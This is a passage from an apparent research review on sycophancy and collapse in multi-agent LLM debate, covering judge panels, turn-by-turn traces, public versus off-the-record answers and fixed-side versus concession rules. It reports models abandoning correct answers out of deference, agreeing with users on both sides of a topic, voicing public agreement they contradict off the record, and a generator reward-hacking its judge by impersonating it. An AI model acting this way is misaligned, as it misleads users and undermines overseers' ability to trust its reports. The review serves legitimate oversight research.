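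The averages for Claude Sonnet 4 hide opposite weaknesses in consultancy and debate. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when its assigned belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when that belief was false. This is what one would expect from a judge that tends to agree with its only adviser, since the consultant argued for the true statement half of the time. After debate, its accuracy rose slightly when the assigned belief was true (91% to 93%) and fell when it was false (13% to 8%). With arguments for both sides, Claude mostly kept the belief it had been given.

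The researchers tentatively suggest several reasons why people benefited more than the models. Debate may help most when it supplies facts that the judge lacks. The human judges knew little about the topics, whereas the models had probably met the relevant facts in training and had less room to improve. The gap in ability between judge and debaters may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, to learn much from them, and the small models may have been too weak to assess their arguments. Models trained mainly to answer questions directly may also be unused to judging debates.

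The assigned beliefs also make the comparison harder. Models had instructions to answer authentically from a given perspective but to revise it if they met strong reasons. A model that kept a false belief may therefore have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate. People had no such conflict. The study did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show which explains the difference, or whether people would keep their advantage on subjects the AI judges did not know.

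### Panels of judges

Adding more judges can bring back the problem of peers agreeing with one another. In the same study, panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed their verdicts after reading a debate. Judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%, and the discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

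Being right gave judges little protection against this pressure. In panels of seven identical models, minority judges with the correct answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those with a wrong answer adopted the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised individual accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the mix of models alone.

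Human judges benefited from a panel without talking to each other. When the researchers combined people's separate verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Where people also discussed the debate together, their individual accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

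## Turn-by-turn records of debates and what they reveal

A debate's final score shows whether the debaters or the judge reached the right answer, but not why. Suppose a bag holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two without putting the first back. The chance that both are red is 3/5 × 2/4, or 3/10. One debater answers 3/10 and the other answers 9/25, which would be correct if the first ball went back into the bag, but by the end both say 3/10.

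The second debater may have written that it forgot the first ball stays out, or it may simply have thanked its partner and adopted the answer. The score is the same either way, but a turn-by-turn record, or trace, can show which happened.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, scored traces for the way in which debaters reached agreement. One of their measures, engagement, is an average over all debaters and all rounds after the first:

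engagement = average of *q* × (change in position)

Here *q* is an AI grader's rating of the debater's reasoning, from 0 to 1. On multiple-choice questions, the change in position is 1 if the debater switched answers and 0 otherwise. A poorly reasoned switch therefore adds little to engagement. When the researchers told debaters to agree without evidence, engagement fell by 64%.

On 100 exam questions, correctness correlated only weakly with reaching a consensus (0.17–0.20) and more strongly with the average of the trace measures (0.52–0.57). When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high trace scores recovered the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates with low scores. These results may be partly circular, since a grader is likely to rate reasoning more highly when it leads to the right answer. One of the measures, responsiveness, also rewards switching to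 an answer that more peers support, so a sycophantic switch would score well unless the grader marked it down for weak reasoning.

### The contents of a useful trace

A useful debate record starts with each debater's private answer and confidence, collected before the debater reads anyone else's answer or learns which side it must defend. Without this entry, a reader can't tell a debater that never believed its assigned side from one that abandoned a belief under pressure.

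At each turn, the record should include the debater's current answer, its confidence, how much it says it agrees with the message it is replying to, and any argument or evidence new to the debate. Stated agreement needs its own entry because a debater can praise an objection and still keep its answer. New arguments also need their own entry because a switch after repetition is more suspicious than a switch after a new point. After the debate, each debater answers once more in private.

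Recording only the beginning and end of a debate would miss changes of position in between. In the NYU code debates, for example, a judge noticed that a debater had changed sides partway through. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) analysed 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade someone, and reports at each turn showed changes in people's opinions that surveys before and after the conversation obscured.

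### An invented five-turn debate

The following trace is invented. Debater A starts with the correct answer to the question about the bag, and debater B starts with the wrong one.

| Turn | Debater | Answer | Confidence | View of the other's last message | New argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before (private) | A | 3/10 | 85% | – | – |
| Before (private) | B | 9/25 | 80% | – | – |
| 1 | A | 3/10 | 85% | – | After one red ball is drawn, two of the remaining four are red |
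| 2 | B | 9/25 | 85% | Disagrees | Three of the five balls are red, so each draw has a 3/5 chance |
| 3 | A | 3/10 | 70% | Partly agrees | None: calls B's method clear, but repeats that one ball is gone |
| 4 | B | 9/25 | 95% | Disagrees | None: repeats that each draw has a 3/5 chance |
| 5 | A | 9/25 | 90% | Strongly agrees | None: thanks B for the explanation |
| After (private) | A | 3/10 | 75% | – | – |
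| After (private) | B | 9/25 | 95% | – | – |

A first concedes in turn 5, when it gives up its answer. In turn 3, A's confidence drops and its tone softens, but this is not a concession because A still defends 3/10.

B made its only argument in turn 2, and A answered it in turn 3. B then repeated itself with more confidence but added no new argument before A conceded in turn 5. A did not identify any mistake in its own working. This harmful flip ended the debate in a wrong consensus. Deference is the most natural explanation, and A's private return to 3/10 supports it.

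The trace does not rule out other explanations. A may have accepted the argument from turn 2 only after rereading it, or may give different answers on different attempts. Repeating a no-peer control several times would test the second possibility.

Small changes to the trace would change the verdict. If B had claimed in turn 4 that the first ball goes back into the bag, A would have had a new argument to consider, although a false one. The consensus would still be wrong, but A's mistake would be failing to check the claim against the question. If B had instead written in turn 4 that it forgot the first ball stays out, and switched to 3/10, the debaters would have agreed on the correct answer because B had found and explained its own error. And if A had privately answered 9/25 at the start and was defending 3/10 only because a researcher assigned it, turn 5 would be an honest statement of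 what A believed.

### Stated agreement without a change of position

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, recorded most of these items in real debates. The debates covered 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each question had a fixed list of options but no correct answer. Two or three models answered independently, then replied to one another for four or five turns.

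Some groups consisted of copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, and others of three different GPT-5.6 models. Mixed groups used GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. At each turn, a debater received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone. It wrote a reply and also reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering, which option it now chose and why. The other debaters saw only the reply.

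Qian analysed the debates in five layers: the agreement debaters reported, the agreement their text expressed, changes of position at each turn, changes in the strength of a position, and the difference between first and last positions. The table gives some results for debates between two models.

| Models | Strong agreement: friendly | Strong agreement: no tone instruction | Strong agreement: hostile | Option switched at a turn | Last option same as first |
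|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% | 94.6% |
| Three GPT-5.6 models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% | 92.2% |
| Mixed | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 94.5% |

Debaters, including those in groups of three, reported strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. Yet 92.2–96.6% of final choices matched the initial ones. Even hostile debaters rarely rejected a message outright, and only 9 of 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree". Instead, copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement, while mixed groups more often expressed qualified disagreement.

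The text of the replies largely matched these labels. An AI grader from another model family, which saw neither the labels nor the tone instructions, gave the same rating in 81.8–92.2% of cases. It matched the middle labels less often and rated about a fifth to a quarter of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement.

By the published percentages, roughly half of all option switches happened when a debater strongly agreed with a peer's pushback. There were 55 such turns out of about 2,000. The debater switched in all 16 turns among copies of one model, all 19 among the GPT-5.6 models and 11 of 20 in mixed groups. When debaters kept disagreeing after pushback, they switched at most 3.1% of the time.

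Strong agreement and switching are linked partly because the prompt required a debater's choice to be consistent with its reply. The nine mixed-group cases without a switch are more surprising, since the debaters strongly endorsed an objection and still kept their option.

One trace shows a reasoned change, in which GPT-5.6 Terra switched its answer after hearing a new argument and identified what its own reasoning had missed. When asked whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, Terra first chose "not a moral issue", because a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that the question is about gay people's lives and relationships, so this option could look like an evasion. Terra accepted the point, explained how it changed the meaning of the question and switched to "morally acceptable".

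To look for smaller shifts, Qian read the probabilities that Qwen and Inkling gave to each option. The probability of the option a debater already held averaged above 90% and barely moved, even after pushback. But Qwen's support for its earlier reasoning softened. It used a seven-point scale to rate its agreement with its previous statement of its position, once after reading the peer's argument and once after neutral filler of similar length. In 46 of 55 cases after pushback, its most likely rating dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree". Inkling's ratings rarely changed.

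Qian also privately told one debater to oppose the message it was answering. The share of its partners' replies that expressed qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of partners that switched options rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

### What Qian's results mean for collapse

Agreeable language is therefore not enough to show that a debate has collapsed. Someone who read only the friendly replies might conclude that the debaters had given up their views, when most had kept them.

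The low rate of switching is consistent with the high disagreement collapse rates that Yao and colleagues reported, because their measure covers only debates that begin in disagreement, while Qian's percentages include many exchanges in which nobody objected. Judging from Qian's published figures, debaters switched in roughly 12–24% of turns that followed a peer's qualified disagreement, compared with about 5% of all turns.

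The procedure may also have encouraged debaters to keep their initial answers. The prompt told them not to change their position merely because they had to report it, and each debater could see its own initial answer throughout. Before answering, Qwen assigned a probability of 45.9% to the option it went on to choose. When it could see its answer, the probability was 93.0%. Qian attributes this jump to the mere act of stating an answer, not to the debate. Researchers who ask for private answers should therefore be careful about showing debaters those answers again.

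Debaters may respond differently to opinion questions than to factual ones. An argument about the bag of balls can expose an error that leaves only one reasonable answer, whereas a debater's option can remain reasonable after a good argument about trust in universities, so the debater may qualify its reasons instead of switching. Survey questions also tend to concern values on which similar models already agree. Without a correct answer, a switch can't be classed as harmful or corrective. Qian's study shows that stated agreement does not always match a debater's position, but it does not measure how often debaters abandon a correct answer.

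### Token probabilities as a sign of weak reasoning

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested whether these probabilities reveal poor reasoning in a debate. One copy of GPT-4o mini argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and a second copy criticised the argument. An AI grader, GPT-5-mini, then rated how well each copy had followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence from the essay. It also flagged serious failures such as invented evidence.

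Higher token probabilities correlated weakly with better ratings, with an average correlation of 0.335 for the model making the case and 0.177 for its critic. Given one response with a serious failure and one without, using token probabilities to pick out the failure would work 80.4% of the time for the model making the case and 63.4% for the critic, compared with 50% for guessing.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. For each type of rating, the researchers tried many summaries of the token probabilities, such as the average over the opening or the variation near the end, and reported the one that worked best. The experiment also covered only essay scoring, one family of models and one grader, and did not test whether token probabilities predicted a correct final score.

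The weak result for the critic is a particular problem for tracing concessions, because a critic that stops criticising is what a researcher wants to detect. Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not whether the debater believes its answer, so a stock phrase of polite agreement could be very predictable even when the agreement has no basis.

### Public and off-the-record answers

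In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) asked debaters for an off-the-record answer at every turn, just before their public one. The researchers told each debater in the prompt that the other would never see this answer. Two copies of a model played colleagues who had to make a decision together, such as whether to promote a candidate, endorse a climate bill or submit a manuscript. Their roles gave them reasons to disagree. The researchers ran 750 five-round debates with ten models.

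In some debates, the prompt gave one debater something to lose by disagreeing openly, such as a career that depended on the other debater, but did not instruct it to agree. Its public and off-the-record decisions then differed in 39.9% of turns, compared with 2.8% when the prompt added no such context. When the added context instead gave the debater reasons to stick to its role, the figure was 0.5%, so extra context alone does not explain the gap. The other debater's public and off-the-record decisions differed in only 0.6% of turns.

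Models varied widely around this average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's public and off-the-record answers differed in 92.0% of turns when the pressure came from past events and 90.7% when it came from expected future ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was 9.3% in both cases. Under pressure from past events, Gemini sided with its partner 98.7% of the time in public and 6.7% off the record. In one debate about a promotion, a debater said off the record that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence" but still considered the evidence for promotion insufficient.

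This comes close to a direct demonstration of agreement for social reasons, but Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that an off-the-record answer is a response to a different prompt, not a direct measure of belief. A model playing a cautious junior colleague may express private doubts because a confidential aside seems to call for them. The gap also did not always come from public politeness. Under pressure from expected future events, DeepSeek V3.2 sided with its partner more often off the record (26.7% of the time) than in public (10.7%).

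In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), models made private decisions, then saw ambiguous public signals from their peers. They misjudged what the others privately thought, and groups publicly converged on outcomes that their members had not privately supported. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found a similar misperception among dissenting models after a group discussion. Private opposition to a policy was 80%, but GPT-4o mini underestimated it by 14 percentage points and Kimi K2.7 by 38. It may therefore be worth recording each debater's estimate of its peers' private views in the trace.

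*Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. When one participant kept repeating a falsehood, the others adopted it privately but rarely endorsed it in public. A researcher who read only their messages would have missed most of this shift in belief. Private answers are therefore worth recording even when a debate seems to end in healthy disagreement.

### Gradual concessions to an arguing user

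Models can also concede step by step to a person who keeps arguing. For *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, including abortion, economic policy, free will and vaccine safety. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user who supported the claim, opposed it or was undecided. Over five turns, the simulated user either asked for the assistant's opinion with growing insistence or argued a case without asking for the assistant's opinion.

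An AI grader normally judged only the assistant's last reply, but the researchers also had it judge every turn in a sample of 300 conversations and obtained complete results for 289. The grader's verdict on the assistant's position stayed the same throughout in only 31.5% of those 289. In conversations with a user who took a side, 44.0% of assistants started without supporting that side and ended up supporting it.

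| User's approach | Assistant on the user's side: first turn | Assistant on the user's side: last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an opinion | 22% | 71% |
| Argues a case | 41% | 78% |

At the last turn, asking assistants for their opinion and simply arguing with them look almost equally effective at producing agreement. In the earlier turns, however, assistants asked for an opinion often declined to give one before giving way under pressure, while many conceded at once when the user simply argued. The final rates of agreement are high. Some of that agreement was probably sincere, but users argued for both sides of each topic, so an assistant with a fixed opinion would agree with only about half of them.

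This result contrasts with the stability that Qian found, although both studies dealt largely with questions of opinion. The lack of a correct answer therefore cannot fully explain why Qian's debaters kept their positions. Those debaters had already committed to an answer and their peers were free to agree with them, whereas the assistants had not committed to one and the user kept pressing one side. The assistants may also defer to a user more readily than to another model, but neither study tested that.

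Nogueira and colleagues selected 200 cases in which an assistant took a side after talking to an undecided user, then had different models argue against that side. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the assistant's position in 71.0% of cases, and Sabiazinho-4, a much weaker model, did so in 58.6%. The stronger model succeeded more often, so the assistant was probably responding partly to the quality of the argument and not just deferring. But the weaker model still succeeded in most cases, which suggests that persistence alone is often enough.

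Some assistants were far less sycophantic. The researchers classed an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with users on both sides. When users argued a case, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this on 7.9% of topics and Kimi K2 on 23.7%, compared with a median of 78.9% for all 13 assistants.

### Errors in the record

Graders make mistakes, and one mistake may change the conclusion drawn from a single trace. In a sample of 50 replies from Qian's debates, a second AI grader agreed with the first on 44, and a human check agreed on 43. The four graders that Nogueira and colleagues compared were unanimous on only 70.3% of conversations. Errors can also skew in one direction. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, a keyword search agreed with human raters 82% of the time on whether a model had conformed, but it put the rate of conformity at 57.8%, while the human raters put it at 70.1%.

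A model's own account of why it conceded raises a different problem. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Compounding Failures in Agentic Persuasion via Taxonomic Strategy Retrieval* (2026) describes debates in which a model writes a hidden analysis before it concedes. In a debate about swearing, the model wrote that by restricting its own children's language, it had already admitted the words were not harmless. The paper calls such notes "verifiable evidence against default LLM sycophancy".

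The note shows only that the model could state a relevant reason, which is more than a bare "I agree" would show. A model that was going to concede anyway could have written the same note. A better test is to replace the argument with filler or an irrelevant argument, as Qian and Hao and colleagues did, and see whether the model still concedes.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of asking it what it believes. *Silent Dissent* (2026) studied models that changed their answers to match a unanimous majority and found that their internal activity still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Strengthening that representation restored the original answer in two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though it was about as easy to detect in Gemma. Information can evidently remain in a model without controlling its output, so this method does not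 settle what the model believes either.

Finally, answers vary when researchers repeat a question. Hao and colleagues found this for factual questions in their no-peer control, and it also happens with private answers and repeated conversations. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave debaters the same survey publicly and off the record. In debates that added no pressure, 35.8% of scores from the debater who was pressured in other debates still differed between the two surveys, though only 2.6% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the final verdict matched in 117.

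One private answer is therefore weak evidence. In the invented debate, A's return to 3/10 could be chance. If A gave 3/10 in nine of ten private attempts before the debate and in nine of ten after it, it would be much safer to conclude that its public switch to 9/25 was only a show of agreement.

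## Comparisons of fixed sides with freedom to concede

The simplest way to stop debaters from giving in is a fixed-side rule, which requires two debaters to defend opposing answers to the end, whatever they come to believe. Whether this works better than letting them concede depends on how capable the judge is and on whether the debaters give up wrong answers more readily than correct ones.

### The case for and against fixed sides

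A fixed-side rule guarantees that the judge hears an argument for each answer, even when the debater with the correct answer would otherwise have given in. The rule also stops both debaters from taking the side they expect the judge to prefer, which models often did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. The people who corrected their beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* read debates between models on fixed sides.

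Fixing the debaters' sides has two drawbacks. One debater has to defend a falsehood, sometimes after its opponent has exposed it. The debaters also can't end the dispute by agreeing, so the outcome depends entirely on the judge. A judge too weak to follow the arguments can only guess between two answers, even if the debaters could have settled the matter themselves.

A prompt may not be enough to enforce the rule, since some debaters concede after being told not to. Training can enforce it more firmly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to write solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, as generator, and to comment on them, as critic. A weaker Gemini model acted as judge and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour and the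 critic's was the share against, so the critic gained only when the judge rejected the solution.

Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, and others to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. By the end, both groups behaved the same way because the reward for opposing outweighed the permission to agree.

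This opposition improved the solutions. Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit the judge's mistakes (the "reward hacking" of the title), for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed much closer to that level as training continued. Preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than runs without a critic.

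A critic that must always object will also object to correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues found that critics learned to quibble over the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, critics won almost every debate by writing at length, and with an even weaker judge they invented quotations. Fixed opposition prevents easy agreement, but the judge then has to recognise bad objections.

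### Disagreement Resolution

Jiang and colleagues compared fixed sides with a procedure they call Disagreement Resolution, in which debaters may change their answers. They took multiple-choice questions from three hard tests: GPQA (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (more than 100 subjects). They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The models answered separately, and the researchers kept 620 cases in which a pair disagreed and one model was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, answered only 11–26% of these questions correctly on their own.

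In the fixed-side debates, each model defended its own first answer for five rounds. This is a mild form of the rule, because neither debater starts out defending an answer that it rejected. Disagreement Resolution also lasts up to five turns, and each turn has the same steps:

1. Each debater reads the other's latest answer and reasoning.
2. It lists the points of conflict and decides who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the crux, the disputed premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
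3. It updates its view, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence.
4. If the answers now match, the discussion stops.

The judge then reads the final positions. If the debaters agree, the judge may accept their answer or overrule it.

Because both debaters move at the same time, they can swap answers. In one question, the task was to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and to give the intermediate result. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, with 3/7 as the intermediate result. Claude began with 3/7 and GPT-4o with 6. In the first turn each switched to the other's answer, and in the second they swapped back. In the third, GPT-4o adopted 3/7 again, but Claude kept it after finding that GPT-4o's method (3 × 7 + 3) used only three of the four numbers. In every turn, GPT-4o adopted the answer Claude had just held and reported high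 confidence.

The fixed-side debate on this puzzle also led the judge to 3/7. By the fourth round, GPT-4o was calling Claude's solution valid while still arguing for 6.

### Accuracy under each procedure

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the two judges. "Two consultants" means that each model made its case without seeing the other's. The better debater's column shows how often that model's first answer was right.

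| Debaters and test | Better debater alone | Two consultants | Fixed sides | Free to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude, GPQA | 60.3 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude, SuperGPQA | 69.3 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o and Claude, HLE | 63.6 | 57.4 | 39.5 | 38.1 |
| GLM and Kimi, GPQA | 65.4 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |
| GLM and Kimi, SuperGPQA | 68.1 | 54.9 | 44.0 | 66.5 |
| GLM and Kimi, HLE | 61.2 | 53.1 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
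| Average | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Judges scored 12.9 points higher on average when debaters were free to concede than when their sides were fixed. Counting each judge separately, eight of the 12 differences were statistically significant, all in favour of freedom to concede. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%, and judges did no better than that with fixed-side debate.

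The advantage over other simple methods was smaller. Freedom to concede beat two independent consultants by 5.1 points but did slightly worse than trusting the better debater. Claude and Kimi were the better debaters on all three tests, so an overseer with a small set of checked questions could have identified them in advance. For GPT-4o and Claude, discussion was less accurate (56.5%) than independent advice (59.3%).

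A pair can also seem to find the truth because its weaker member gives in to the stronger one. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each debater was initially right about half of the time. Freedom to concede still scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the published scores average 58.8%, against 42.4% for fixed sides. Always following the same debater would score about 50% on the remaining questions, so agreement did favour the truth overall.

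However, it did so on only two of the tests. On the balanced questions, debates with freedom to concede scored 66–77% on GPQA and 60–67% on SuperGPQA. On HLE, GLM and Kimi scored 49–52%, and GPT-4o and Claude only 34–36%. Wrong answers to the hardest questions may look more convincing than right ones, in which case discussion will spread them. Judges of fixed-side debates also scored below 50%, so either the arguments misled them or they sometimes chose an answer that neither debater had defended.

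The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also failed to guard against wrong consensus. The debaters nearly always agreed, and the judge accepted 605 of their 607 agreed answers. Its accuracy figures imply that more than a third of those answers were wrong.

The experiment also changed more than the freedom to concede. The prompts for Disagreement Resolution asked debaters to compare their reasoning point by point, and the judge learned whether they had agreed. In the fixed-side debates, arguments had a 150-word limit and the judge read a debate between opponents. Part of the 12.9 points may come from these differences. A cleaner test would change only whether debaters may switch sides.

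### How often each model switched

Jiang and colleagues report how often each model kept or abandoned a correct answer, and how often it kept or abandoned a wrong one. These percentages pool the three tests and count turns, not debates, so a long discussion counts several times. GPT-4o, for example, kept a correct answer in 5.8% of its turns and abandoned one in 36.1%. It therefore held a correct answer at the start of 41.9% of turns and gave it up in 86% of those. The same calculation for each model gives:

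| Model | Switches when correct | Switches when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o's pattern looks like default agreement because it switched almost every time, about as often from correct answers as from wrong ones. Kimi, by contrast, gave up wrong answers much more often than correct ones. In the simple model of switching, two debaters with GPT-4o's rates would reach a consensus no more reliable than a coin toss.

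The rates also suggest whose answer each pair settled on. If the two debaters decide independently in each turn, an agreement between GPT-4o and Claude would be right 89% of the time when Claude began the turn with the correct answer, but only 13% of the time when GPT-4o did. For GLM and Kimi, the figures are 86% when Kimi began with the correct answer and 38% when GLM did. GPT-4o and Claude therefore mostly settled on Claude's answer, while Kimi was somewhat more open to correction by its weaker partner, GLM. Under the same assumption, GPT-4o and Claude would swap answers in about 40% of turns, which may be why they took longer to agree.

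GPT-4o's stated confidence was no better a guide to whether its answer was right. The researchers converted high, medium and low confidence into probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and scored them against the outcome. If GPT-4o never reported low confidence, its scores imply that it reported high confidence in 61–67% of the turns it ended with a right answer and 64–71% of those it ended with a wrong one.

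The same conversion undermines the paper's test of its own theory. Even a debater that was always right and always highly confident would score (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625. Theorem 3 guarantees an advantage only for scores below that, so no debater could have met its condition.

GPT-4o's behaviour has other possible explanations. Claude was initially right in about 65% of their disputes, so deferring to it was not a bad policy, even if GPT-4o could not tell when to make an exception. GPT-4o may also have changed many answers just because it was asked again, and the experiment had no control without a peer to test this.

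A debater that concedes so readily, whatever the cause, would be a poor safeguard against a dishonest one. If GPT-4o conceded at the same rate to an opponent that never did, it would abandon a correct answer within two turns 98% of the time. Jiang and colleagues assume that debaters are honest and say that both procedures are vulnerable if one is not. Under fixed sides, though, the judge would still hear the case for the correct answer.

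### Prompts for and against sycophancy

Prompts meant to change how agreeable the debaters were had almost no effect. On the 126 GPQA questions on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, the researchers gave one debater or the other a prompt that encouraged or discouraged sycophancy. Accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3%, a difference of two questions. The debaters also kept and abandoned answers about as often as before.

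The sycophancy prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, but this is weak evidence that deference is harmless. The prompt told a debater to validate the other party and avoid contradicting it, but with the goal of making the other party adopt the debater's position. This use of flattery to persuade gives a debater no reason to abandon its own answer. GPT-4o also switched answers so often by default that a prompt could hardly have made it more compliant. The prompt against sycophancy addressed deference more directly by telling debaters to state disagreement plainly when the other party was wrong or uncertain, but it also left accuracy almost unchanged.

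### Stronger judges

The advantage of freedom to concede disappeared with better judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude debates, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each test by their accuracy without help. Freedom to concede was 6.3 points better for the weakest judge, while fixed sides were 3.7 and 2.8 points better for the other two.

The accuracy formula predicts this, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one pair of debaters and the judges were close in ability. Gemma ranked above GPT-4o-mini on GPQA by answering two more of the 126 questions correctly.

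### Critics who may agree or disagree

A critic that chooses its own side is a compromise between the two rules. Elasky and colleagues tested such critics in May 2026 on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The critic was a second copy of the proposer's model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The critic first declared whether it agreed with the solution, and then both debaters made two rounds of speeches. Neither could change sides during the speeches, so the experiment tested only initial agreement, not concession under pressure.

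A critic clearly raised the judge's macro-F1 in only three of the five model pairs, the first three in the table below. The published error rates show whether critics agreed too readily, and the table converts them into approximate shares of the wrong or correct solutions.

| Debaters / judge | Critic approves wrong solutions | Critic rejects correct solutions | Judge approves wrong solutions: consultancy | Judge approves wrong solutions: debate |
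|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 22% | 1% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 51% | 3% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 27% | 5% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 53% | 4% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 37% | 16% | 38% | 43% |

The critics agreed too readily, and two of them approved about half of the wrong solutions they saw. The first three critics still caught enough errors to help their judges. The gpt-oss critic missed more errors than its judge missed after consultancy, so it could offer little help.

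The critics may have been lenient for reasons other than deference. In the transcripts that an AI reviewer examined, critics that approved a wrong solution had nearly always accepted the proposer's framing of the problem, such as its guess at the rule behind a puzzle. Two copies of one model are likely to find the same mistaken rule plausible. The instructions also favoured agreement. In the programming debates, critics were told to agree if a solution was reasonable and warned that they would lose if they disagreed with a solution judged correct.

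Elasky and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tested, a reward to discourage careless agreement in future training. A proposer and critic who agreed would earn nothing if they were right, and both would lose if they were wrong.

### The judge a critic can help

A judge can benefit from a critic even if it can solve few of the problems itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles alone, yet its verdicts improved with a critic, whereas the gpt-oss-20B judge solved 59% of the programming problems and gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues attribute the gains to having a critic that is better than the judge and a judge that checks the critic's claims. Each of the five pairs had either both advantages or neither, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough.

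A judge can also be strong enough to need little help from a critic. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. The stronger judge scored much higher after consultancy (0.805 versus 0.692) but about the same after debate (0.837 versus 0.833). A critic therefore helps most when the judge can verify an objection but would not have found it alone.

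Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. For the three pairs that gained, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not they read the later speeches. A second consultant could not replace the critic. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller judge worse.

Comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems, and debate scored higher than consultancy for all three pairs they tested. But two of the three judges did at least as well with only the proposed solution and no speeches as they did after debate. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 with the solution alone. The proposer's speeches had persuaded judges to accept wrong solutions, so on these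 problems the critic mostly undid that harm. Only the larger Qwen pair did better with debate than with the solution alone (0.690 versus 0.641).

Telling the judge to distrust the debaters can also lead to wrong verdicts. Under the original prompt for programming problems, judges had to treat the proposer's defence as biased and work through an example themselves. In one debate, the proposer and critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but the judge overruled them. It claimed that one line would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line before it prevented that.

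With a simpler prompt that left out these instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy and changed little after debate. The gpt-oss-20B judge fell from 0.787 to 0.732 after debate, partly because it produced more verdicts the software could not read. An instruction to be sceptical can therefore lead a judge to reject honest agreement, and its effect varies between models.

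## Tests of added rules against premature agreement

Some milder rules let debaters change their answers but try to stop them from doing so without a reason. A good rule would prevent harmful flips while allowing corrective ones. Most tests of these rules report only accuracy or a sycophancy score, so they seldom show whether a rule does both.

### Instructions and roles that create dissent

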